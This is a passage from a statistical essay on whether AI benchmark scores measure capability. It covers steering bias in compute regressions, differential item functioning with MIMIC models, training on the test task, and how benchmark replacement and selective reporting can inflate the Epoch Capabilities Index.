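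Indirect evidence suggests that exogeneity does not hold for AI. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models on training compute, release period and developer. Some developers consistently got more from their compute than others. These differences explained 14% of the variation in scores, and another 47% was specific to individual models. A little over a fifth of the variation left unexplained by compute and release period therefore comes from stable differences between developers.

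If the same share of ζ were permanent in the example and the rest were new in each generation, γ* would be 0.59. The true persistence is probably higher, since a good training method may last two or three generations without lasting from 2022 through 2025. On the other hand, a regression on a single benchmark cannot separate general capability from a developer's lasting skill at that test.

### Weak steering

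Perhaps developers respond to scores only a little. The example's formula simplifies to γ* = (0.5 + d)/(1 + d²), which gives these values when the true effect is 0.5:

| Steering strength, d | Fitted coefficient, γ* |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

The bias shrinks as d gets smaller, roughly in proportion when d is small, but at d = 0.1 it is still almost a fifth of the true effect. As d increases, the bias stops growing at around d = 0.6, because the data then increasingly follow the steering rule, whose slope 1/d gets flatter as the response gets stronger.

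When developers use compute to repair weak results, d is negative and the bias is downward. At d = −0.5, compute and scores are uncorrelated because more compute went where results were weaker. An analyst would estimate that compute has no effect, and the model would fit perfectly, even though each unit of compute raises capability by 0.5.

The coefficient can be biased even if such responses cancel out on average. In the earlier case of an even split between d = 0.5 and d = −0.5, the pooled data give a γ* of 0.59 and still satisfy all five restrictions. Developers who reinforce success produce wider differences in compute, so their AI models have more influence on the slope.

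Whether a given d counts as weak depends on how much compute varies for other reasons. With d = 0.1, γ* is 0.52 if the variance of w is 4, but 0.87 if it is 0.25. The best argument that the bias may be modest in practice is that compute probably varies a lot for other reasons. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, AI models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, and budgets and chip supplies probably explain much of that range. But comparing only AI models from the same developer and period removes many of those differences. If the remaining compute choices respond to scores, this more careful comparison may be more biased.

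### The direction of the bias in practice

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, applies this reasoning to a well-known estimate of how fast AI algorithms improve. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published that estimate in 2024, separately from the work on linking benchmarks described earlier. They used data on language models' prediction error, size, training data and date, and attributed to better algorithms any improvement over time that growth in model size and data did not explain. Whitfill objects that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are in small experiments. The estimated effect of scale then includes part of the effect of algorithms, or the reverse.

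The bias could go either way. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make scale look more powerful than it is. Alternatively, a company with better algorithms may already be ahead and see no need for more data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5% a year, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. Whitfill warns that these figures depend heavily on how much algorithm quality varies, which nobody knows.

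Whitfill also compares the observational study's estimate with experiments in which researchers train AI models with the same algorithm on different amounts of data. Selection cannot occur in these experiments, and the exponent that measures the benefit of data is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the observational study. If selection explained the whole gap, the observational study would have overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine.

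That explanation requires an implausibly strong correlation. In Whitfill's simplified model, the estimated exponent is the true one multiplied by 1 + c, where c is the slope of hidden algorithm quality on log data among AI models from the same year. To get from 0.37 to 0.04, c has to be about −0.89. A developer with ten times as much data as a rival would have to use it almost eight times less efficiently, so the extra data would hardly help. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass figure and accepts that the two results could differ for many other reasons. Selection may well explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

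Ho and colleagues note that fitting one slope to all AI models would probably overstate how much capability rises with log compute, because algorithms improved as compute grew. Their main analysis therefore compares only models from the same family, trained with the same algorithms and data. This is safer but leaves a small sample, with about five models per family.

An upward bias would also affect the main conclusion of Mertens and colleagues, that compute drives progress at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B with the much larger GPT-4.5, whose MMLU-Pro score is higher by 2.5 units of log-odds (a scale on which scores near 0% or 100% are spread out). Their regression predicts a gain of 2.9 from compute alone, so GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size. If steering had inflated their slope from 0.5 to 0.8, as in the example, compute would contribute only 1.8. That estimate is probably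 too low, because their controls for period and developer remove some sources of bias. But the controls do not remove a developer's tendency to scale up whichever of its own methods works best. Developers have ample scope to do this, since models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date.

Exogeneity can also fail when no score influences compute. Researchers have found that recent algorithmic improvements help large AI models far more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have produced such algorithms because they were scaling up compute and needed methods that would work at that scale. Compute plans would then have shaped ζ, so the two would be correlated even if d were zero. The coefficient γ* would include the benefit of algorithms that the industry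 invented for larger amounts of compute, a benefit that a single developer would not get by adding compute to an existing method.

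## Measurement invariance: telling capability gains from benchmark-specific gains

Exogeneity also rules out direct effects, which can occur even if nobody chose training inputs in response to scores. If some training teaches a skill that helps on only one test, equally capable AI models will get different scores on that test, and an analyst has to work out how much of a higher score comes from capability.

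### Unfair questions in school tests

Measurement invariance is the condition that a benchmark relates to capability in the same way for all AI models and at all dates. In formal terms, once η is fixed, the distribution of scores must not depend on anything else about the model, such as who trained it or on what data. A direct effect violates the condition. With one cause x, the score on benchmark i becomes

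yᵢ = λᵢη + δᵢx + εᵢ

where the direct effect δᵢ (delta) is the number of points that one more unit of x adds when capability stays the same. The advantage of chat-template models on IFEval was probably an effect of this kind.

Educational test makers have long dealt with the same problem. A mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able classmates who play it. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Comparing the two groups' success rates is not enough to detect it, because the groups may also differ in mathematical ability.

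A MIMIC model can allow for both differences because it treats group membership as a cause of ability and can also include its direct effects on individual questions. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) credits Bengt Muthén and his co-workers with extending the model in the 1980s from continuous scores to right-or-wrong answers. In this version, a direct effect of 0.69 on a question means that pupils in one group have twice the odds of answering it correctly as equally able pupils in the other.

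Muthén's applications included teaching, which closely parallels AI training. A lesson on fractions may make a pupil better at mathematics, or it may help with only the two fraction questions on the test. *Instructional Sensitivity in Mathematics Achievement Test Items* (Muthén, Kao and Burstein, 1988) looked for questions on which pupils' performance depends on what they have been taught. *Opportunity-to-Learn Effects on Achievement* (Muthén, Huang and colleagues) later proposed methods for estimating how "opportunity to learn" affects results when pupils also differ in earlier performance and background, and illustrated them with two national American surveys.

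### Why one benchmark has to be fair

Now suppose that x may have a direct effect on every benchmark. Substituting η = γx + ζ into the score equation gives

yᵢ = (λᵢγ + δᵢ)x + λᵢζ + εᵢ

Take any number k, subtract it from γ, and add kλᵢ to each direct effect. The new slope of benchmark i on x is

λᵢ(γ − k) + δᵢ + kλᵢ = λᵢγ + δᵢ

which is the old slope. The residuals, λᵢζ + εᵢ, contain neither γ nor any δ, so they stay the same too. Nothing observable has changed, and no amount of data can reveal which value of γ is right. The two accounts differ only in what they mean by capability, since the latent variable in the new one is η − kx.

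Chen and colleagues give the same result for right-or-wrong questions. They also cite a theorem that, with two groups and at least three questions, this shift is the only thing the data do not determine. If the analyst knows that benchmark 1 has no direct effect, δ₁ must stay at zero, so kλ₁ = 0. Since λ₁ is not zero, k must be zero, which removes the remaining ambiguity. Psychometricians call a question known to be fair an anchor. If the loadings may also differ between groups, the data do not determine the unit of capability either, so the anchor must also have the same loading in every group.

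A MIMIC model with four benchmarks, one cause and all four direct effects is not identified, even though it has only 13 free parameters and the data provide 14 observable numbers. Ten of those numbers describe the residuals and carry no information about γ. That leaves four slopes to determine five unknowns (γ and the four direct effects).

### Two readings of the same gains

In an invented example, four benchmarks again have loadings of 1. The cause x is now the amount of post-training, which is everything developers do after the initial training on general text. Developers choose it without regard to scores, so direct effects are the only complication. Each extra unit of post-training raises the first three scores by 0.9 each and the fourth by 0.5.

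A MIMIC model without direct effects implies four equal slopes, so a large enough sample will lead the analyst to reject it. These are some of the ways to repair it:

| Account | Effect on capability, γ | Direct effect on benchmarks 1–3 | Direct effect on benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 4 is unfair | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| A mixture | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Developers targeted benchmarks 1–3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
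| Capability did not rise | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the top row, post-training raised capability by 0.9, and the fourth benchmark understates the gain, perhaps because it requires an answer format that post-training discourages. In the third row, capability rose by 0.5, and developers also trained for the first three tests. All four rows fit the data equally well. A plain average of the scores rises by 0.8, which overstates the gain in capability by 60% if the third row is true.

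Common statistical procedures choose the top row. The AIC and BIC favour it because it needs one direct effect, while the third row needs three. Chen and colleagues' method, designed for tests without a known anchor, selects the account with the smallest sum of absolute direct effects, which is 0.4 for the top row and 1.2 for the third. If developers did target the first three benchmarks, the method will still choose the top row, and a larger sample will make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

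Chen and colleagues state that this choice assumes most questions are fair. With equal loadings, their method is sure to find the true account if more than half of the questions are fair. If the largest loading is twice the smallest, more than two-thirds must be fair for the guarantee to hold. That assumption is reasonable for a school exam, where the test makers expect a few bad questions and have experts revise or remove them.

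It is much less reasonable for AI benchmarks. Developers have the most to gain from training for well-known tests, and index makers are likely to include those same tests. Adding six other popular benchmarks to the example could widen the wrong majority from 3–1 to 9–1.

*Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that all developers target benchmarks equally. Equal targeting would leave comparisons between their AI models unaffected. The paper describes a game in which developers can put resources into benchmark-specific improvements, and proves that under ordinary evaluation the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that every developer would keep given the others' choices. The game is a simplification, but it offers no support for assuming that targeting settles at a common level.

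Unfair questions can be in the majority even when nobody is targeting particular questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same questions in English and in other languages, after allowing for differences in overall performance. On MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, 48.3% of the questions differed significantly from English in the average language, and 63% did in Swahili and Telugu. On MMLU, the average was 31.8%, but the figure for Swahili was 69%. The study compares languages rather than developers, and the percentages depend on the choice of anchor questions. Even so, an analyst could not safely assume that most questions were fair in Swahili.

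*Position* (2025) argues more generally that we cannot assume measurement invariance across language models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. It accepts that a leaderboard can still encourage useful competition. This distinction is fair, because a scoring rule is enough to run a contest but not to support a claim about capability, which also requires invariance.

### Targeting that nobody records

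In the example, the analyst at least knew how much post-training each AI model had received. Outsiders rarely know how much of it was aimed at benchmarks. If t is this unrecorded targeting and τᵢ (tau) is its effect on benchmark i, the score equation becomes

yᵢ = λᵢη + τᵢt + εᵢ

Stanford AIMS Lab uses an equation of this form for any irrelevant influence on several questions, such as a habit of choosing option A. An influence that affects a single question just adds to that question's error, but one that affects several questions acts as a second common factor.

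Targeting is impossible to detect from the scores when it raises them all in proportion to their loadings. With a suitable unit for t, every τᵢ then equals λᵢ, and

yᵢ = λᵢ(η + t) + εᵢ

This is a perfect one-factor model, but its factor is capability plus targeting. A MIMIC model will estimate the effect of compute on that sum. Suppose large developers can afford more targeting, so that each extra unit of log compute goes with 0.2 more units of t. A true compute effect of 0.5 will then be estimated as 0.7, and the error will not show up in the model's fit.

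General practice in answering exam questions might come close to this pattern, if it raises scores most on the benchmarks that best reflect capability. When the effects are not proportional, some of the effect of targeting shows up as extra factors or misfit, and the rest stays in the general factor.

*DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) covers a related case, in which group membership is not recorded and the analyst infers it from the answers. Again, the data alone do not determine the capability difference between the groups, but one question known to be fair is enough to fix it. For unrecorded targeting, which can vary by degrees, the analyst needs more than that.

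#### How many unsteered benchmarks are enough

Unsteered benchmarks, which measure the same capability but did not influence the training of the AI models compared, can help separate capability gains from benchmark-specific gains. As in the earlier example of permanent income, the analyst needs either three of them, or two and an exogenous cause of capability. In both cases, the errors on these benchmarks must be unrelated to one another.

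Suppose capability has a variance of 1, targeting has a variance of 0.5, the two are uncorrelated, and all loadings are 1. Any two steered benchmarks then have a covariance of 1.5. An analyst who has only steered benchmarks will find a factor with a variance of 1.5 and call it capability, although a third of that variance comes from targeting. Any pair that includes an unsteered benchmark has a covariance of 1. With unsteered benchmarks, the analyst can therefore estimate the variance of capability as 1 and attribute the remaining 0.5 to something that only the steered benchmarks share.

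A single unsteered benchmark would not be enough to separate capability gains from targeting. Its covariance of 1 with the steered benchmarks would also arise if there were no targeting, capability had a variance of 1.5, and the new benchmark had a loading of two-thirds, since 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. With two unsteered benchmarks, a steered one can sometimes replace the exogenous cause, but only if whatever raises its score does not affect the errors on either unsteered benchmark.

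If the developers who most target certain benchmarks in training also build the most capable AI models, those benchmarks will seem more sensitive to capability than they are. Benchmarks that developers don't target will still measure capability correctly.

### Newer AI models at equal compute

The best evidence that unequal preparation distorts real comparisons comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The paper uses "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training, even without leaked answers. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the initial training, while others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, chose their data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) similarly separates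 contamination by test questions from overtraining on a type of task.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, not yet tuned for chat, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They regressed accuracy on log compute and on whether the model dated from after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

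They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which rose from the level of random guessing. Models trained with more compute still scored higher, so the fine-tuning did not make all models equal.

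As a check, the researchers recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same material and comparing them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. These leads disappeared when both groups received further fine-tuning.

The most telling result came from changing the question format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag questions have four possible answers, but the usual test, called cloze evaluation, does not list them for the model. It measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models scored about equally on this test. When the researchers listed the same answers as options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to cloze evaluation reduced their lead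 there from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead, because it depended on the format and not on the questions.

These results have the same structure as the example with four benchmarks. For the same compute, newer models score much higher on the multiple-choice versions but barely higher on the cloze versions. Either the cloze versions are fair and the newer models are no more capable for their compute, or the multiple-choice versions are fair and the cloze versions hide real progress. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true, but the fine-tuning experiments are evidence for using the cloze versions as the anchor. The multiple-choice material came to only 30 million tokens, while even the least-trained of the 56 models had already seen about 300 billion. So little extra training is unlikely to have given the older models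 a year's worth of general progress.

The conclusion is less secure for mathematics. After the common fine-tuning, the estimated advantage of newer models was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and zero on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K data are compatible with a real improvement of up to about six points. The causal interpretation also assumes that the fine-tuning was enough to make any earlier practice irrelevant. The comparison, which covers models from 2021 to 2024, holds compute fixed, so it does not measure how much growth in compute raised capability.

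#### What unequal preparation does to the general factor

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the experiment to 61 AI models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Fine-tuning raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs. On average, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% of the time after it.

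The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. If unequal preparation had raised all scores in proportion to their loadings, its effect would already have been part of the general factor that the first component captures, and removing it would not have made the benchmarks agree better. Much of the effect must therefore have been specific to particular benchmarks. There may also have been a proportional part, which fine-tuning would have removed too.

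Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had imposed the common ranking by measuring how well the original models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. No developer could have trained them on that text, so for base models it comes close to an unsteered benchmark. The base models' ranking on this test agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), which makes it unlikely that fine-tuning imposed the common ranking on them. For chat models the agreement was only 0.51, but chat tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

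The size of the improvement may not carry over to other settings. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and the researchers left out six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. Benchmarks on which common fine-tuning practice works badly are the most likely to have weakened the result.

### When practice is a real gain

Developers can reply that practising a type of task is a legitimate way to get better at it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They recall the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on thousands of programming tasks because a benchmark contains them may make the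 model better at programming.

Whether the gain counts as capability depends first on how the analyst defines capability. If MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, the newer models' extra points were a direct effect, because they almost disappeared under cloze evaluation. For someone who needs an AI model to take multiple-choice exams, the same points were a real improvement. Training on tax law might likewise have a direct effect that raises only a tax benchmark. That gain would be useful to a tax adviser, but it would not be evidence that the AI model had also become better at chemistry.

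The deciding evidence is whether gains transfer to tasks that the training did not imitate. In the example with four benchmarks, a developer could train two copies of an AI model, give one an extra unit of post-training, and test both on an unsteered fifth benchmark with a loading of 1. If the extra training raises the fifth score by 0.9, capability rose by 0.9 and the fourth benchmark was unfair. If it raises the score by 0.5, developers had targeted the first three. If the score does not rise, capability did not rise, and even the fourth benchmark had a direct effect. The analyst must know the fifth benchmark's loading from other data, because a capability gain of 0.9 would also raise the score by 0.5 if the loading were 0.56.

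The new test has to differ enough in format that skill specific to the old test's format does not help, but be close enough in substance that a real gain would raise the score. MMLU does not meet the second condition for the Arena fine-tuning described earlier, which doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard and barely changed the MMLU score. We would not expect better conversation to improve exam knowledge, so the flat MMLU score does not prove that conversational ability stayed the same.

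shash42 suggests a way to choose suitable tests. The maker of a benchmark should imagine an AI model trained on similar tasks until it scores 90%, and ask what that model would still be unable to do. Actual training can also expose shortcuts. According to the post, AI models can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark meant to require images, without seeing the images. Practice on such questions could raise the score a good deal without improving anyone's ability to interpret a picture.

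Researchers can also test whether one model's lead over another survives when both get the same practice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, did this for mathematical reasoning. They trained each model on one solved problem, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, where they rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original by an average of 27 percentage points in published scores. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage.

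Familiarity with the task is unlikely to explain a lead that survives equal practice, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill had probably become better at mathematics. Leads that disappeared with practice are harder to interpret. Wang and Heckel attribute many of them to familiarity, but the practice was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is also how some of the fine-tuned versions had gained their lead. The practice might therefore have taught the original model the same real skill. Testing both models on unfamiliar mathematical tasks, before and after the practice, would help separate the two explanations.

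## Comparing models over time when the benchmarks change

Measurement invariance also has to hold across dates, which is hard to ensure when the tests change. Benchmarks become too easy for new AI models within a few years, so researchers write harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index nevertheless compares models from 2023 with models from 2026 by estimating the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

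### One formula for every benchmark

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z, called the logit of the score, into a score between 0 and 100%. A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%.

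The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

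Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α) together, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 observed scores. If a 2023 model and a 2024 model were both tested on one benchmark, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model were both tested on another, adding the two differences in capability gives the difference between the 2023 and 2026 models.

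The index uses only scores, so it has no causal coefficient that steering could bias. But steering can bias the slope when someone regresses the index on compute, as Ho and colleagues do to measure how fast algorithms improve. Using the slope within three families of Llama models, they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates for the individual families range from no fall to fiftyfold. A single slope fitted to all models gives an estimate of 2.7-fold a year.

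### The frontier since 2023

These are some of the record-setting models in data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Two have no interval because they define the scale.

| AI model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
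| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without this ability, the frontier rose by 6 points a year.

Scores have continued to rise with newer models. Lee reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 11 November 2026, the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* listed it at 169, behind a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was at the upper limit of the interval.

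GPT-6 Astra's score changed by three points, or about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. A model's score can change when new benchmark results for it are added. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the score can also shift slightly when the model's own data have not changed, because the models are fitted jointly.

### When a benchmark becomes easier to pass

Suppose developers start training on tasks like those in a benchmark, and this adds 0.7 to a model's logit without making it more capable. If C equals D, the score rises from 50% to σ(0.7), or 67%. The benchmark has become easier for this generation of models, but the formula uses the same D at every date, so the extra 17 percentage points count as progress.

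Dividing 0.7 by the slope converts the error into index points. The error is 3.3 points on ARC-AGI, or three months of progress at the current rate, and almost 9 points on WeirdML, or seven and a half months. These figures assume the model has no other scores, but the index requires at least four. If a model has four mid-range scores on equally steep benchmarks and only one is inflated, the error shrinks to about a quarter. If developers prepare for all four benchmarks, the error does not shrink.

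Re-estimating difficulty D from newer data does not solve the problem. If every benchmark becomes k points easier for newer models, their scores depend on C − (D − k) = (C + k) − D, where C is capability. Easier benchmarks and more capable models would therefore fit the data equally well. As with comparisons between developers, the analyst needs at least one benchmark that has not drifted.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so the index overestimates some models' capabilities. It adds that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seem to do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind the leading proprietary models than the index indicates.

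### How replacement can compound the error

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and new ones must then replace them. Repeated replacement can make a single error recur.

In an invented example, all slopes are 0.1, and developers can prepare for an established benchmark but not for a new one. Preparation again adds 0.7 to the logit. The old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, and its successor has a true difficulty of 135.

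| AI model | True capability | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | 50% | not taken | 130 |
| Second | 135 | 77% | 50% | 142 |
| Third | 140 | not taken | 77% | 154 |

The second model's true lead over the first is 5 points, but preparation for the old benchmark adds 7 points to its index. Since this model scores 50% on the new benchmark, the fit sets the new benchmark's difficulty at 142 instead of 135. The third model's index is measured from that inflated difficulty, and its own preparation adds another 7 points. From the first model to the third, capability rises by 10 points and the index by 24, even though the formula reproduces every score exactly.

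If everyone had kept the old benchmark, the third model would have scored 85% on it and received an index of 147. Preparation would have added 7 points only once, instead of each time a benchmark was replaced.

The real index uses dozens of overlapping benchmarks, and developers do not prepare equally for all of them, so its error is probably much smaller than in this example. Ho and colleagues also leave out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised agent programs for SWE-bench Verified. Still, Epoch AI looks for diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used benchmarks, and developers have the strongest reason to prepare for the widely used ones.

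The models also influence which benchmarks exist. A new test attracts attention if it distinguishes between the best current models, so its makers try to make it slightly too hard for them. They may drop questions that the best current model answers correctly. A later model that is equally capable but has different weaknesses would then score higher on the remaining questions, and the index would show a gain.

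Ho and colleagues expect the fit to overestimate the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A subject can therefore gain influence over the index because researchers produce many tests for it, without anyone deciding that it matters more.

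### Scores that nobody publishes

Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Whether the missing scores bias the estimates depends on why they are missing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* attributes the patchier coverage of smaller models to Epoch's focus on testing frontier models. This makes estimates for small models less precise but does not bias them, as long as the decision to test a model is unrelated to whether it would score above or below what its capability predicts.

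If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the five most flattering results, the other five scores are what statisticians call "missing not at random", because whether a score is missing depends on the score itself.

Suppose a model's logits vary around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer publishes only those above the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, the published logits will be too high by 0.4 on average. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, this adds 4 points to the model's index, or more than three months of progress. If an equal number of scores come from testers who publish everything, the error falls to about 2 points.

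Epoch AI relies on this remedy. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores "regardless of outcome". That reduces the bias in proportion to the share of independent scores, but more of the scores on older benchmarks come from developers' own reports. When a model had several results under different test settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favours models tested under more settings.

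If all developers were equally selective about which scores they report, the benchmarks would look easier than they are, but comparisons between models would still be valid. A change in reporting habits would bias comparisons over time. If developers become more selective as competition grows, the index will rise faster than capability.

### What ten points mean

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores alone can show that one model did better than another, but not that two improvements are equal, because the size of an improvement on the scale depends on the assumed curve. On the logistic curve σ, a rise in score from 50% to 73% is as large a step as one from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second step would be about two-thirds the size of the first.

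The ambiguity extends to the whole scale. An analyst could relabel capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 as 1, 2 and 4 and adjust each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the second gap would now be twice as large as the first. The only assumption that rules this out is that all benchmarks have the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. It is not obvious why science questions, visual puzzles and long programming tasks should share a shape, and the scores are too few and too noisy to show whether they do.

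Long distances on the index depend less on the choice of curve than short ones do. At each stage of a long rise in the index, some benchmarks have mid-range scores, where most plausible curves nearly agree. A different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models and might reverse some close pairs, but the broad order and the steady rise should remain. Even the models' plain ranks, which contain no distances, have a correlation of about 0.97 with their index values.

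This defence is convincing as long as the new curve is the same for every benchmark. It does not cover a curve whose shape changes gradually from easy benchmarks to hard ones, which could bend the whole trend. The high correlation with ranks is also little evidence that the distances are right, because a developer who divides one large improvement into ten small releases makes ranks rise faster without speeding up progress.

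The index's points are easier to interpret alongside an outside measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the index began, Epoch AI equated 5 points with roughly a doubling of the horizon. By that conversion, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. Linear progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and we cannot tell from the scores which scale is linear in capability.

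Scores on either scale do not translate directly into usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The most prominent conclusion that depends on distances on the index is that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated that it rose about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after. In simulations without any acceleration, the original detection method still found one 38% of the time on average. The estimated factor of 1.95 is also just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set.

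A change in the benchmarks could also explain the steeper trend. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Suppose that reasoning always improves by 20 points a year and everything else by 8, and that the index roughly averages the two. If reasoning goes from a quarter of the benchmarks to three-quarters, the index goes from rising 11 points a year to rising 17, even though neither skill is improving faster than before.

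Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. This fits this account, since slopes could be steeper because the common scale has shifted towards the skills on which recent models differ most, but they could also be steeper because the new tests are better made.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML. It compared eight kinds of trend by how well each predicted later data. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The finding held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

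On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on its unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect. But the result is equally consistent with the speed-up coming from a changing mix of benchmarks, which could not affect a trend measured on one benchmark.

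The agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker support than it appears, because METR's collection also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will look faster once models reach them, and both measures will seem to speed up at about the same time.

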